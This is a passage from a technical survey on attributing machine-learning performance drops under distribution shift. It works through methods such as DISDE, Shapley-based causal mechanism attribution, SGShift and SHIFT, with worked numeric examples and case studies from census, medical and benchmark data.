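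Engstrom and colleagues explained how this could happen despite the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each photo, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. Suppose workers select clear photos 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet photos but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are clear. Among photos that 8 of 10 workers selected, 95% of those from ImageNet are clear, but only 52% of those from Flickr. Matching on the measured frequency therefore lets in many doubtful Flickr photos that workers happened to select often.

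To check this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each photo in ImageNetV2 and in part of ImageNet. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original measurements, which Recht and colleagues had used for the matching, the averages were 71% and 73%. Stricter requirements for workers may explain why both new averages are higher, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between the datasets, because the workers did not know which dataset a photo came from. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original data with five ratings per photo instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, which also supports the explanation.

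They then reweighted the ImageNetV2 photos to have the same selection frequencies as ImageNet, which divides the drop into two parts:

ImageNet accuracy − ImageNetV2 accuracy = (ImageNet accuracy − reweighted accuracy) + (reweighted accuracy − ImageNetV2 accuracy)

The first part is the unexplained drop, and the second is the effect of selection frequency. The total drop averaged 11.7 points across many classifiers. Reweighting by the 40 ratings left 5.7 points unexplained, but even 40 ratings are somewhat noisy, so a smaller version of the same bias remained. A standard correction, which estimates the bias by leaving out one rating at a time, reduced the unexplained part to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this last estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points, or about 70% of the drop.

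The remaining 3.6 points could come from differences between workers, changes in what workers accept as a correct label, or other differences between the photos. Overfitting is also possible again, because the evidence that newer models lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2 is no longer clear. Before the correction, each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet went with a gain of 1.13 points on ImageNetV2. After it, the gain was 1.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.09.

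Selection frequency corresponds to age in Kitagawa's decomposition, and the calculation changes the rates first and the composition second. The calculation works because both datasets contain photos across the range of selection frequencies. But with dozens of inputs, the target may contain many examples unlike any in the source.

### Comparing risks where inputs overlap

If the source has no examples with input x, an analyst cannot estimate the conditional risk R_P(x) from the data. Suppose the source in the age example had contained only young patients. The analyst could not tell whether the 30% error rate for old patients in the target reflects a changed relation between inputs and labels or whether old patients had always been hard to predict.

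The method of Cai and colleagues, called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), therefore compares R_P and R_Q on a shared distribution S, which is concentrated where source and target overlap:

s(x) = p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], rescaled to sum to one

The value of s(x) is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are large. Where one is much smaller than the other, s(x) is roughly proportional to the smaller one, and it is zero where either is zero. In the age example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308 for young patients and 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143 for old ones. After rescaling, the shared population is 68.3% young and 31.7% old.

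DISDE then moves from source to target in three steps. Writing E_S for the average over the shared distribution, and E_P and E_Q for averages over the source and target, the performance drop is

E_Q[R_Q(x)] − E_P[R_P(x)] =
(E_S[R_P(x)] − E_P[R_P(x)]) + E_S[R_Q(x) − R_P(x)] + (E_Q[R_Q(x)] − E_S[R_Q(x)])

The first term measures the effect of changing the inputs from source to shared, and the last measures the effect of changing them from shared to target. The middle term measures the effect of changing p(y|x) while the inputs stay fixed. The three terms add up exactly to the performance drop because the intermediate averages cancel.

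| Population | Error rates used | Overall error rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 80% young | Source | 8.0% | |
| Shared, 68.3% young | Source | 9.8% | 1.8 (X shift, source to shared) |
| Shared, 68.3% young | Target | 16.3% | 6.6 (Y\|X shift) |
| Target, 50% young | Target | 20.0% | 3.7 (X shift, shared to target) |

Before rounding, the changes add up to 12 points. Kitagawa's two orders gave a rate effect of 6 or 7.5 points, and the Y|X term lies between these two values because the shared population lies between source and target. DISDE thus resolves the question of order by making the comparison on one particular population.

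Cai and colleagues suggest a remedy for each term. A large source-to-shared term means that inputs that were already difficult in the source have become more common, so reweighting the old training data may be enough. If the Y|X term is large, the remedy is to collect new target labels or additional input variables that explain the change. A large shared-to-target term means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source, so the developer may need to collect more examples of them.

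### Estimating the terms with a domain classifier

Nobody can draw examples from the shared distribution directly, so DISDE reweights the examples it has. With equally large source and target samples, the procedure is:

1. Train a domain classifier on the inputs. Let π(x) be the probability it gives that an example with input x comes from the target.
2. Weight each source example by π(x) and each target example by 1 − π(x).
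3. Calculate the weighted average loss in each sample. The results estimate E_S[R_P(x)] and E_S[R_Q(x)].
4. Calculate the ordinary average losses in source and target, and take the three differences.

In the age example, an ideal classifier gives a young patient a 38.5% probability of coming from the target and an old patient 71.4%. With 100 patients in each sample, the 80 young source patients have a total weight of 80 × 0.385 = 30.8, and the 20 old ones have 20 × 0.714 = 14.3. In the target, the totals are 50 × 0.615 = 30.8 and 50 × 0.286 = 14.3. Both weighted samples are therefore 68.3% young.

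When the samples differ in size, that difference also affects the classifier's probabilities. Dividing both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the target's share of all examples, removes this effect.

These weights are more stable than the importance weights q(x)/p(x). When the classifier's probability for a source example rises from 99% to 99.5%, the example's importance weight doubles, but its DISDE weight rises only from 0.99 to 0.995. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) had proposed such weights for comparing treated and untreated patients. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky proved there that if outcomes vary equally around their averages in both groups, these weights give the most precise comparison in large samples among all weights that give the groups the same distribution of inputs.

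As in a classifier test, the analyst should train the domain classifier on different examples from the ones it weights, because examples it had memorized would get weights close to zero. Cai and colleagues split the data into parts and weight each part with a classifier trained on the others. They also recommend checking whether the average of π(x) matches the target's actual share of the examples, and whether the weighted samples have similar inputs. They estimate standard errors by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

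### Employment models on census data

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on employment models trained on 2018 US census data. They partly constructed the shifts, so they knew in advance which terms should be large.

The first case is the West Virginia model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 61% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs could have different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE attributed most of the drop to Y|X shift. A new model that used education, still trained only on West Virginia data, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

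The other two cases used training data with too many young people. One training set contained nobody over 25, and the other included all ages but over-sampled the young. Predicting employment is easier for people up to age 25, most of whom are still in school, so accuracy fell when the models were applied to the general population.

| Training data | Source to shared | Y\|X | Shared to target | Remedy tried | Target accuracy before and after |
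|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61%, 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Young people over-sampled | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight existing data | 69%, 80% |

The standard errors were between 0.3 and 1.0 points, so the largest term in each row is well beyond what chance would explain. DISDE correctly separated the Y|X shift from the two X shifts. But the test favoured DISDE, because each shift had one dominant cause that Cai and colleagues had introduced themselves. A large Y|X term does not show which input is missing, so an analyst who did not know it was education would have had to guess.

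The evidence for using the split to choose a remedy is weaker. Cai and colleagues report only one remedy for each case, so it is unclear whether another would have done worse. In the over-sampled case, they suggested reweighting because the source-to-shared term was larger than in the case without older people. But the shared-to-target term was more than twice the source-to-shared term, which by their own guide would favour collecting new data. Reweighting nevertheless raised accuracy by 11 points.

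The two X terms are a poor guide to whether a target contains new kinds of people. In the age example, the shared-to-target term is twice the source-to-shared term, even though every kind of target patient also occurs in the source. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between these terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating them as similar in practice. Inspecting the domain classifier directly may be more informative. In the case without older people, age was the classifier's most important input, as expected.

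Reweighting probably helped so much because the employment model was simple. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and each tree could apply at most two tests to a person's data. A more flexible model might have gained less.

### Other choices of shared distribution

Many distributions lie between source and target, and the terms of the decomposition depend on which one the analyst chooses. Cai and colleagues consider two alternatives. One takes the smaller of p(x) and q(x) at each input. The other uses p(x) + q(x) but drops every input where the ratio of the smaller density to the larger is below a cutoff. Each distribution is rescaled to sum to one. In the age example, the ratio is 0.625 for young patients and 0.4 for old ones, so a cutoff of 0.5 excludes all old patients.

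| Shared distribution | Share young | Source to shared | Y\|X | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq/(p + q) | 68.3% | 1.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Smaller of p and q | 71.4% | 1.3 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| p + q, cutoff 0.3 | 65% | 2.25 | 6.75 | 3 |
| p + q, cutoff 0.5 | 100% | −3 | 5 | 10 |

With a cutoff of 0.3, the shared population is halfway between source and target, and the Y|X term equals Kitagawa's rate effect of 6.75 points. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 on the same data changes the terms drastically. On the census data, the first two definitions gave similar results. The third was sensitive to its cutoff, and Cai and colleagues advise against using it.

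The analyst also has to choose what to hold fixed. In place of x, DISDE can use other information about each example, such as a photo's selection frequency, the features a neural network has learned, or the label y. Using the label separates a change in class proportions from a change in p(x|y). For the toy pneumonia model under the mixed shift, the error rate rises by 16 points. DISDE attributes about 8.4 points to the inputs and 7.6 to p(y|x) when it uses x. When it uses the label, it attributes 17.3 points to the change in p(x|y) and −1.3 to the change in class proportions. Both splits are correct, but the second is closer to the cause, which is new scanners that produce spurious shadows. The analyst would have to know about the scanners to prefer it.

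### Little overlap and few labels

The Y|X term describes only inputs that source and target share. In the census example, where the training data included no one over 25, the term was zero, so the model did equally well on young people in both samples. The term provides no evidence about older people, because the source has no conditional risk for them. The shared-to-target term includes any drop in performance on older people, whatever its cause.

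Overlap between source and target shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and each input's mean differs between source and target by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best domain classifier is right 54% of the time with one input, 84% with 100 inputs and 99.9% with 1,000. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) proves that requiring some minimum overlap at every combination of input values restricts how far two groups can differ, and that the restriction tightens as inputs are added. When the classifier can separate the samples, most of DISDE's weights approach zero and its estimates depend on a few unusual examples.

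Removing inputs would increase the overlap, but it can also create a Y|X shift, as leaving out education did. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same trade-off in studies of medical treatments. Recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that the comparison between treated and untreated patients accounts for every relevant difference, but it also makes it easier to predict who receives the treatment, which leaves fewer comparable patients.

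*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts DISDE to consumer surveys in which a language model plays the respondents. The simulated consumers are the source, a company's real customers are the target, and the quantity to explain is the difference between their average answers. Reweighting can help if the simulated panel contains too many young city dwellers, but not if the model's answers overstate how much those people want a product.

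Tigre and Souto propose checking overlap before making any correction. As a rule of thumb, they consider overlap poor if reweighting a panel of 10,000 would leave the equivalent of fewer than 100 respondents. But this measure can fail when there is almost no overlap, because a classifier that separates the groups perfectly may give all simulated consumers the same tiny weight, and equal weights make the panel look like a full sample. Tigre and Souto therefore also reject a panel if the domain classifier's AUC exceeds 0.95.

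Even with good overlap, two of DISDE's three terms depend on R_Q and therefore require target labels. In the age example, an analyst with an unlabelled batch could estimate only the source-to-shared term of 1.8 points. With 100 labelled target patients, the standard error of the Y|X term would be about 3.6 points, even if the analyst knew the source error rates exactly. The estimate of 6.6 points would be less than two standard errors from zero.

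### Gains and losses that cancel

Large changes can offset each other and leave only a small drop in performance. In the toy pneumonia example, an outbreak causes a label shift, but the error rate stays at 10%. DISDE gives a source-to-shared term of 2.9 points, a Y|X term of −2.9 and a shared-to-target term of zero. An analyst who looked only for a drop in performance would have no reason to run the decomposition.

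The Y|X term can also hide changes, because it is itself an average. The error rate falls from 31% to 10% for patients with a shadow on their X-ray, but rises from 2.7% to 10% for those without one. The model classifies patients without a shadow as healthy, and they are now nearly four times as likely to be ill. The Y|X term is still negative, which on its own would suggest that the change in p(y|x) had only helped.

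Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Accuracy may have fallen sharply for one group of patients even though the overall difference is small. They add that a shift in the inputs (X) and a shift in the outcome given the inputs (Y|X) may harm different groups, which would need different remedies. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, object that totals for X and Y|X shift suggest only a few broad remedies. For instance, if a few diagnoses account for most of an X shift, a hospital still has to find out which ones, and whether its patients changed or only the way its staff record their illnesses.

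## Attributing the drop to mechanisms, variables and subgroups, from 2021

An analyst has to divide the X and Y|X totals further to find out which diagnoses account for a shift, or which patients it harms. Some methods do this with a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly causes. Others try to do it without one.

### Mechanisms as players

Given a causal graph without loops, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable:

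p(v₁, …, vₙ) = p(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × p(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes, and each factor is called a mechanism. If age affects blood pressure and both affect the risk of death, the mechanisms are p(age), p(blood pressure | age) and p(death | age, blood pressure). In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) proposed attributing a change in a distribution to changes in these mechanisms. They assume that one mechanism can change without affecting the others. When a population ages, for example, the distribution of blood pressure changes too, even if p(blood pressure | age) stays the same. Comparing the variables one at a time would then show changes in both age and blood pressure, although only the mechanism p(age) changed.

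Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied the idea to a model's loss. For any set T of mechanisms, they define a hybrid distribution P_T, which takes the mechanisms in T from the target and all others from the source. The value of the set is

v(T) = expected loss under P_T − expected loss under P

The value of the empty set is zero, and the value of the full set is the performance drop. In the language of game theory, the mechanisms are players who produce the drop together, and the Shapley value gives each player j its share:

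φ_j = sum over all sets T without j of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with j added) − v(T)]

The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of T change before j. With three mechanisms, the weight is 1/3 if j changes first, 1/3 if j changes last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases where j changes second.

The age example has two mechanisms, the age mix and the relation between age and the label, which determines the error rates.

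| Mechanisms taken from the target | Error rate | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0 |
| Age mix | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| Error rates | 14% | 6 |
| Both | 20% | 12 |

Composition accounts for ½ × 4.5 + ½ × (12 − 6) = 5.25 points of the drop, and rates account for ½ × 6 + ½ × (12 − 4.5) = 6.75. This is Kitagawa's symmetric split, since with two players the Shapley value is the average of each player's contributions in the two orders.

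Shapley values always add up to the drop, and a mechanism that did not change gets zero. However, they do not predict how much repairing one mechanism would help. If the hospital's patients became as young as before but the new error rates at each age stayed, the overall error rate would fall from 20% to 14%. That is an improvement of 6 points, while the Shapley value for the change in age is 5.25 points.

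Nobody can sample from the hybrid distributions, so Zhang and colleagues estimate v(T) by reweighting labelled source examples. The weight for one mechanism is

w_i = [q(v_i, parents) / p(v_i, parents)] ÷ [q(parents) / p(parents)]

Two domain classifiers estimate the two ratios, and the weight for a set of mechanisms is the product of their individual weights. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 subsets, so larger graphs require approximations.

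The method assumes that the analyst knows the graph and observes every variable in it, and that the shift consists of independent changes to one or more mechanisms. It also assumes that each mechanism can produce in the source whatever it produces in the target, because otherwise some weights would be infinite.

Budhathoki and colleagues' original method can attribute a change in the joint distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or a change in a summary such as average income. Neither involves a model's loss. Suppose y equals x plus the same noise distribution in both source and target, and the model predicts y = x. If the average of x shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, but the squared error stays the same, so Zhang and colleagues' method correctly attributes no change in loss to the shift in x.

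### One drop with two possible causes

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to argue that attribution requires causal knowledge. A model predicts y as a·x, and the loss is the squared error. In the first scenario, the label causes the input: y has mean μ₁ and variance 1, and x is y plus noise of variance 1. Then the mean of y moves to μ₂. In the second scenario, the input causes the label: x has mean μ₁ and variance 1, y is x plus noise, and the mean of x moves to μ₂. In both, the expected loss rises by

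(1 − a)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

With a = 0.5 and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, the rise is 0.25 × 4 = 1. All of it comes from the mechanism for y in the first scenario and from the mechanism for x in the second.

The example proves that the size of a drop does not determine its cause, but an analyst with labelled samples from both environments can also compare the average y at a given x. This average moves from x/2 to x/2 + 1 in the first scenario and stays at x in the second. A plain split into X and Y|X shift would therefore assign the whole rise to Y|X in the first scenario and to X in the second, without any graph.

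In the first scenario, y causes x exactly as before and the labels are merely higher on average, which is a label shift. The plain split could still mislead an analyst here, because its Y|X term suggests that the relation between input and label has changed. The analyst might then collect new labels for retraining. An analyst who also checked p(x|y) would find it unchanged and might guess the right causal direction, because one change is a simpler explanation than two. This check no longer helps if both mechanisms change. Any joint normal distribution of two variables fits either causal direction equally well, so the analyst has to get the causal graph from outside the data.

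### Two medical case studies

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on records from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The Shapley value for age was 0.0108, or 29.5% of the rise.

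They created part of this shift by removing some older patients from the training data, so they expected age to matter, but its correct share of the drop is unknown. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the drop shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than training on the merged data or on the few Southern patients alone. About 70% of the rise came from other mechanisms, and they left remedies for those to later work.

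A more demanding check is to change one mechanism on purpose and see whether the method identifies it. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, using brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres. Seven annotators had outlined the lesions. They measured performance with the Dice score, which reflects how much the predicted and outlined areas overlap.

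| What the researchers changed | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both cases, the average attribution is larger for the correct mechanism. But the spreads exceed the averages, so the attribution for a single pair of annotators or centres could easily be larger for the wrong mechanism.

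### Protection against a wrong statistical model

Estimating a hybrid distribution is the weak point of these methods, because either ingredient can be wrong. To predict the source model's error rate at the target's age mix, an analyst can learn the error rate at each age and average it over target patients, or reweight the source patients. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine the two:

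Estimate = average of g(x) over the target + weighted average of [loss − g(x)] over the source

Here g(x) is the predicted loss. Suppose g ignores age and predicts 8% for everyone. Its average over the target is 8%, 4.5 points too low. In the source, the actual error rate is 3 points below this prediction for young patients and 12 points above it for old ones. With correct weights, each group counts for half, so the correction is (−3 + 12)/2 = 4.5 points, which gives the correct estimate of 12.5%. If g is right and the weights are wrong, the differences between actual and predicted loss average zero within each age group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

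With more variables, the estimator uses a chain of regressions and a set of weights for each link. Each link needs only a correct regression or correct weights, not both. When Quintas-Martinez and colleagues misspecified either the regressions or the weights in simulations, the combined estimator was as accurate as the one that used only the correctly specified part. This protection failed when they misspecified both.

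The method requires only a causal ordering of the variables, not the full causal graph. It can calculate contributions as Shapley values or by changing the mechanisms one at a time in causal order, from the earliest cause to the outcome. In the age example, the second approach attributes 4.5 points to composition and 7.5 to rates. It needs far fewer hybrid distributions than Shapley values do, but its result again depends on the order in which the mechanisms are changed.

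Quintas-Martinez and colleagues applied Shapley values to hourly wages in a 2015 US survey, in which women earned $7.91 less than men on average. Women's education narrowed the gap, their occupations widened it by slightly more, and most of the gap came from wage differences between women and men with the same education and occupation. Budhathoki and colleagues had used the same graph for 1994 US census data, but found that occupation given education was the main driver. The contributions of education, and of income given education and occupation, were close to zero.

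The comparison does not show which estimate is better, because the two studies differ in year, estimator and outcome (the 1994 data record only whether a person earned over $50,000). But studies can agree on the graph and still disagree on the causes. Multiple robustness also does not protect against a wrong causal order or an unobserved common cause.

### Ranking variables without a full graph

Feng and colleagues' hierarchical decomposition requires the analyst only to separate baseline variables W, such as age and sex, from later ones Z, such as diagnoses. It first splits the drop among changes in p(W), p(Z|W) and p(Y|W, Z), in that order. It then ranks the variables in Z by how much they contribute to each of the last two terms.

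The ranking requires a definition of a shift in only some of the variables. For the inputs, Feng and colleagues suppose that the chosen variables take their target distribution and that the others respond to them as in the source. For the outcome, they suppose that the new risk depends on the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen variables. Either guess may be false, so they score it by how well it reproduces the pattern of changes across patients:

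Value = 1 − (average squared error of the guess) / (average squared change in performance)

Suppose accuracy fell by 10 points for men and 2 points for women in a dataset with equal numbers of each. Predicting a fall of 6 points for everyone gets the average right but scores 1 − 16/52, or 69%. Predicting 9 points for men and 2 for women gets the average wrong but scores 99%. Shapley values computed from these scores then rank the variables. In a simulation where only one variable's mechanism had changed and a second variable changed in response to the first, this method ranked the first variable higher, while three simpler methods ranked the second higher.

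One of their case studies concerns a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because the two groups had different distributions of inputs. A test comparing the groups' averages found significant differences in nearly every variable. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and the other for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish which diagnosis mattered more.

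Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look only at Y|X shift and ask for the smallest set of features that explains it. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model h(x) fixed and learns a correction from labelled target examples:

log odds of y in the target = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ

A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the features that keep a nonzero δ are the ones that may have shifted. This avoids training a separate target model, which would need more labels and could make errors that look like changes in many features. A stricter version adds a "knockoff" of every feature, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no relation of its own to the label. A feature counts as shifted only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff.

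To test this, Lyu and colleagues simulated labels for three healthcare datasets and changed how the labels related to a few known features. The table gives the AUC when the simulation and the predictor used different types of model. Here, the AUC is the probability that a feature whose relation to the label changed ranks above one whose relation did not.

| Method | Diabetes readmission | COVID-19 hospitalization | Hospital expenses |
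|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression on the difference between two models | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Difference in Shapley values of features | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SGShift | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SGShift with knockoffs | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

On the third dataset, the knockoff version found over half the shifted features with 100 labelled target examples and over 85% with 500, at a false positive rate of 5%. These simulations favour SGShift because they add a change in selected features to the original model's prediction, and SGShift fits changes of that form.

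On real COVID-19 records from before and after the Omicron variant, SGShift's top feature was respiratory failure, which had become less closely associated with hospitalization. This agrees with laboratory evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less easily. Lyu and colleagues also examined 87 cases in which an income model performed worse after being transferred from one US state to another. A correction using fewer than half the features was enough to repair each model, and many needed fewer than 5%. A short list of features is therefore useful for repairing a model, but Lyu and colleagues point out that SGShift finds differences in prediction, not direct causes. A feature can enter the correction because it is a proxy for an unrecorded variable.

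### Trends and breaks in time series

Hospital monitors record a sequence of values for each patient, and the change that matters may be in a trend instead of an average. In *Going Beyond Static*, Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) therefore summarize each series by properties such as its mean, slope, dominant frequency and number of sudden breaks. To score a property S, they compare the model's risk in target and source among patients who match on all the other properties:

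Score(S) = average of [R_Q(all properties except S) − R_P(all properties except S)]

Their estimator corrects predicted losses with weights, much like the estimator for the age example. They use neither a causal graph nor Shapley values, reasoning that the question concerns one property while the others stay constant.

If the relation between the properties and the outcome has changed, the resulting harm is counted in the score of every property, even those whose own distribution has not changed. The scores therefore do not divide the drop among the properties. It is more useful to compare each score with the score for leaving out nothing, which is the ordinary Y|X term.

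Liu and colleagues tested the method on intensive care records from 23,100 patients. They trained a model to predict deaths using patients with an average age of 57, then applied it to patients with an average age of 77. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 73.8%, and age had the highest score. In another test, they trained the model on the last 24 hours of each stay and applied it to the first 24. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.2%, and the trend in a rating of the patient's physical activity scored highest.

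The most convincing result came from a model that predicts the need for mechanical ventilation. Its accuracy fell by 12.4 points when Liu and colleagues applied it to new patients and to the second day instead of the first. The ten highest-ranked properties all described time series, which suggested that the change of patients contributed little to the drop. The researchers then tested the model on the new patients' first day, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

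### Finding the patients who lose most

Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, a procedure that looks for groups with large performance drops that the average hides. The analyst chooses a minimum group size, such as 5% of patients, and a tolerance for the drop. The first test's null hypothesis is that a change in the inputs has not lowered performance by more than the tolerance in any group of at least that size. A second test does the same for Y|X shift.

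Searching every possible group would be impossible, so SHIFT uses one part of the data to choose a group and the other part to test it. For the Y|X test, it uses the first part to predict each patient's loss in source and target, and selects the patients whose predicted loss is higher in the target by more than the tolerance. In simulations with a tolerance of zero, SHIFT detected a Y|X shift confined to a subgroup in 56% of trials, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6% for MMD. For a change in inputs, the rates were 94% for SHIFT, 0% for the kernel test and 46% for MMD.

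If SHIFT finds a harmed group, it tests whether a change in one variable, or a small set of them, could explain the harm in every group to within the tolerance. The null hypothesis is that the explanation is adequate, so a variable remains a candidate explanation unless the test rejects that hypothesis. With few patients, a variable can remain a candidate only because the test had too little power to exclude it.

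Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to one serving mostly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The leading suspected cause of both types of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant. Reweighting patients would not have fixed the error, because the variable's meaning had changed.

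Different methods can still attribute a performance drop to different variables. For models that predict public health insurance and move from Nebraska to Louisiana, Feng and colleagues' decomposition ranked income first, whereas SHIFT identified demographic variables as a group that could explain the harm. The two analyses used different samples and models, and Feng and colleagues included age, sex and race among the baseline variables, which their method does not rank. Updating the model only for the subgroup that SHIFT identified as harmed, and only on the demographic variables, raised its AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining it for everyone on all variables gave an AUC of 73.0%, but the confidence intervals of the two updates overlap.

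### Whether the analyst needs a graph

A graph is most useful when a common cause is unrecorded or changing. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) explains that a change in a common cause can alter p(y|x) even though the label still depends on its true causes as before. In the earlier example, where smoking declines and a cancer model uses only age, SGShift could attribute the change to age, although ageing is as dangerous as it was. A graph that included smoking would attribute the change to p(smoking | age), but only if someone had recorded who smoked.

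One objection to the method is that analysts rarely know the causal graph. Budhathoki and colleagues concede that if the data and background knowledge do not determine the graph, they do not determine the Shapley values either. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote, examines the method on revenue data from online sales. In simulations, the method ranked the causes correctly with the right graph and enough data, but failed when the graph was wrong or missing an arrow. It was also unreliable with only 30 observations, about a month of daily figures. For one real vendor, its contributions for page views and for the share of visitors who buy were swapped relative to those from a simple arithmetic decomposition, and nobody knew which result was right.

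Zhou and colleagues also object that when the variables have a single causal order, Shapley values average over "impossible orders". This objection seems too strong, because the order in which variables cause one another does not fix the order in which their mechanisms change. Doctors can revise a diagnosis before or after the population ages, and the 6-point and 4.5-point estimates of the composition effect are each correct for one of those orders.

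The graph-free methods have worked well enough for deciding what to inspect next. SHIFT led its inventors to a faulty variable, and the time-series scores led to a check that confirmed them. In both cases, people supplied the causal knowledge afterwards, by examining how the hospitals extracted their data or by designing a new test set. An analyst needs a graph to predict the effect of changing one mechanism while the others stay the same. None of these case studies compared a repair based on a graph with one based on a graph-free split, so there is little direct evidence about which approach leads to better decisions.

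Software partly avoids this problem, because engineers can often trace which tables and transformations produce each input. Leest and colleagues treat each step that computes the model's inputs as a separate mechanism and group everything outside the pipeline into one. They can then estimate the harm from a failed join without knowing why subscribers cancel.

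## Which kinds of shift real datasets contain, from 2023

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how common each type of shift is, which case studies of single models do not show. It applies DISDE, which splits a performance drop into X and Y|X parts, to many pairs of real populations in a benchmark called WhyShift. In most pairs with a large drop, Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the drop.

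### The WhyShift benchmark

WhyShift uses three datasets from the US census and two on traffic. The models predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a young adult has moved in the past year, whether someone on a low income has public health insurance, whether a road accident causes a long delay, and whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes. The source is usually one US state or city and the target another, but some comparisons use different years in the same state. Liu and colleagues also created an X shift from Californian income data, with 80% young people in the source and 80% older people in the target.

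For each pair, they trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They then used DISDE to divide the model's drop in accuracy, adding the two X terms together. The table shows the seven pairs they examined most closely. For the last column, they trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. R² is the share of the variation in these models' target accuracy that a straight line based on source accuracy explains.

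| Source and target | Drop in points | Y\|X part | X part | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 9.2 (89%) | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Moving, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 6.8 (82%) | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 16.1 (100%) | 0 | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 10.2 (62%) | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 13.0 (60%) | 8.6 | 0.04 |
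| Insurance, New York in 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 0.8 (13%) | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0 (0%) | 11.2 | 0.84 |

Most of these shifts are mixed, and the smaller part is easy to overlook. Y|X shift dominates between Nebraska and Louisiana, but X shift still accounts for 6.3 points. That is more than X shift accounts for between 2010 and 2017, where it dominates. Liu and colleagues chose the seven pairs to cover a wide range of Y|X shift, so they are not evidence of which mixture is typical.

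### How often Y|X shift dominates

The published totals are inconsistent. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues write that 169 pairs had drops above 8 points and that Y|X shift was the main cause in 80% of them. In the body of the paper, they write that it caused over half the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and over 60% of the drop in 70.2%. But according to their appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs in the seven settings, whatever the size of the drop. The 87.2% and 70.2% apply only to the pairs with drops above 8 points. The paper does not give the number of such pairs, but the percentages would fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47.

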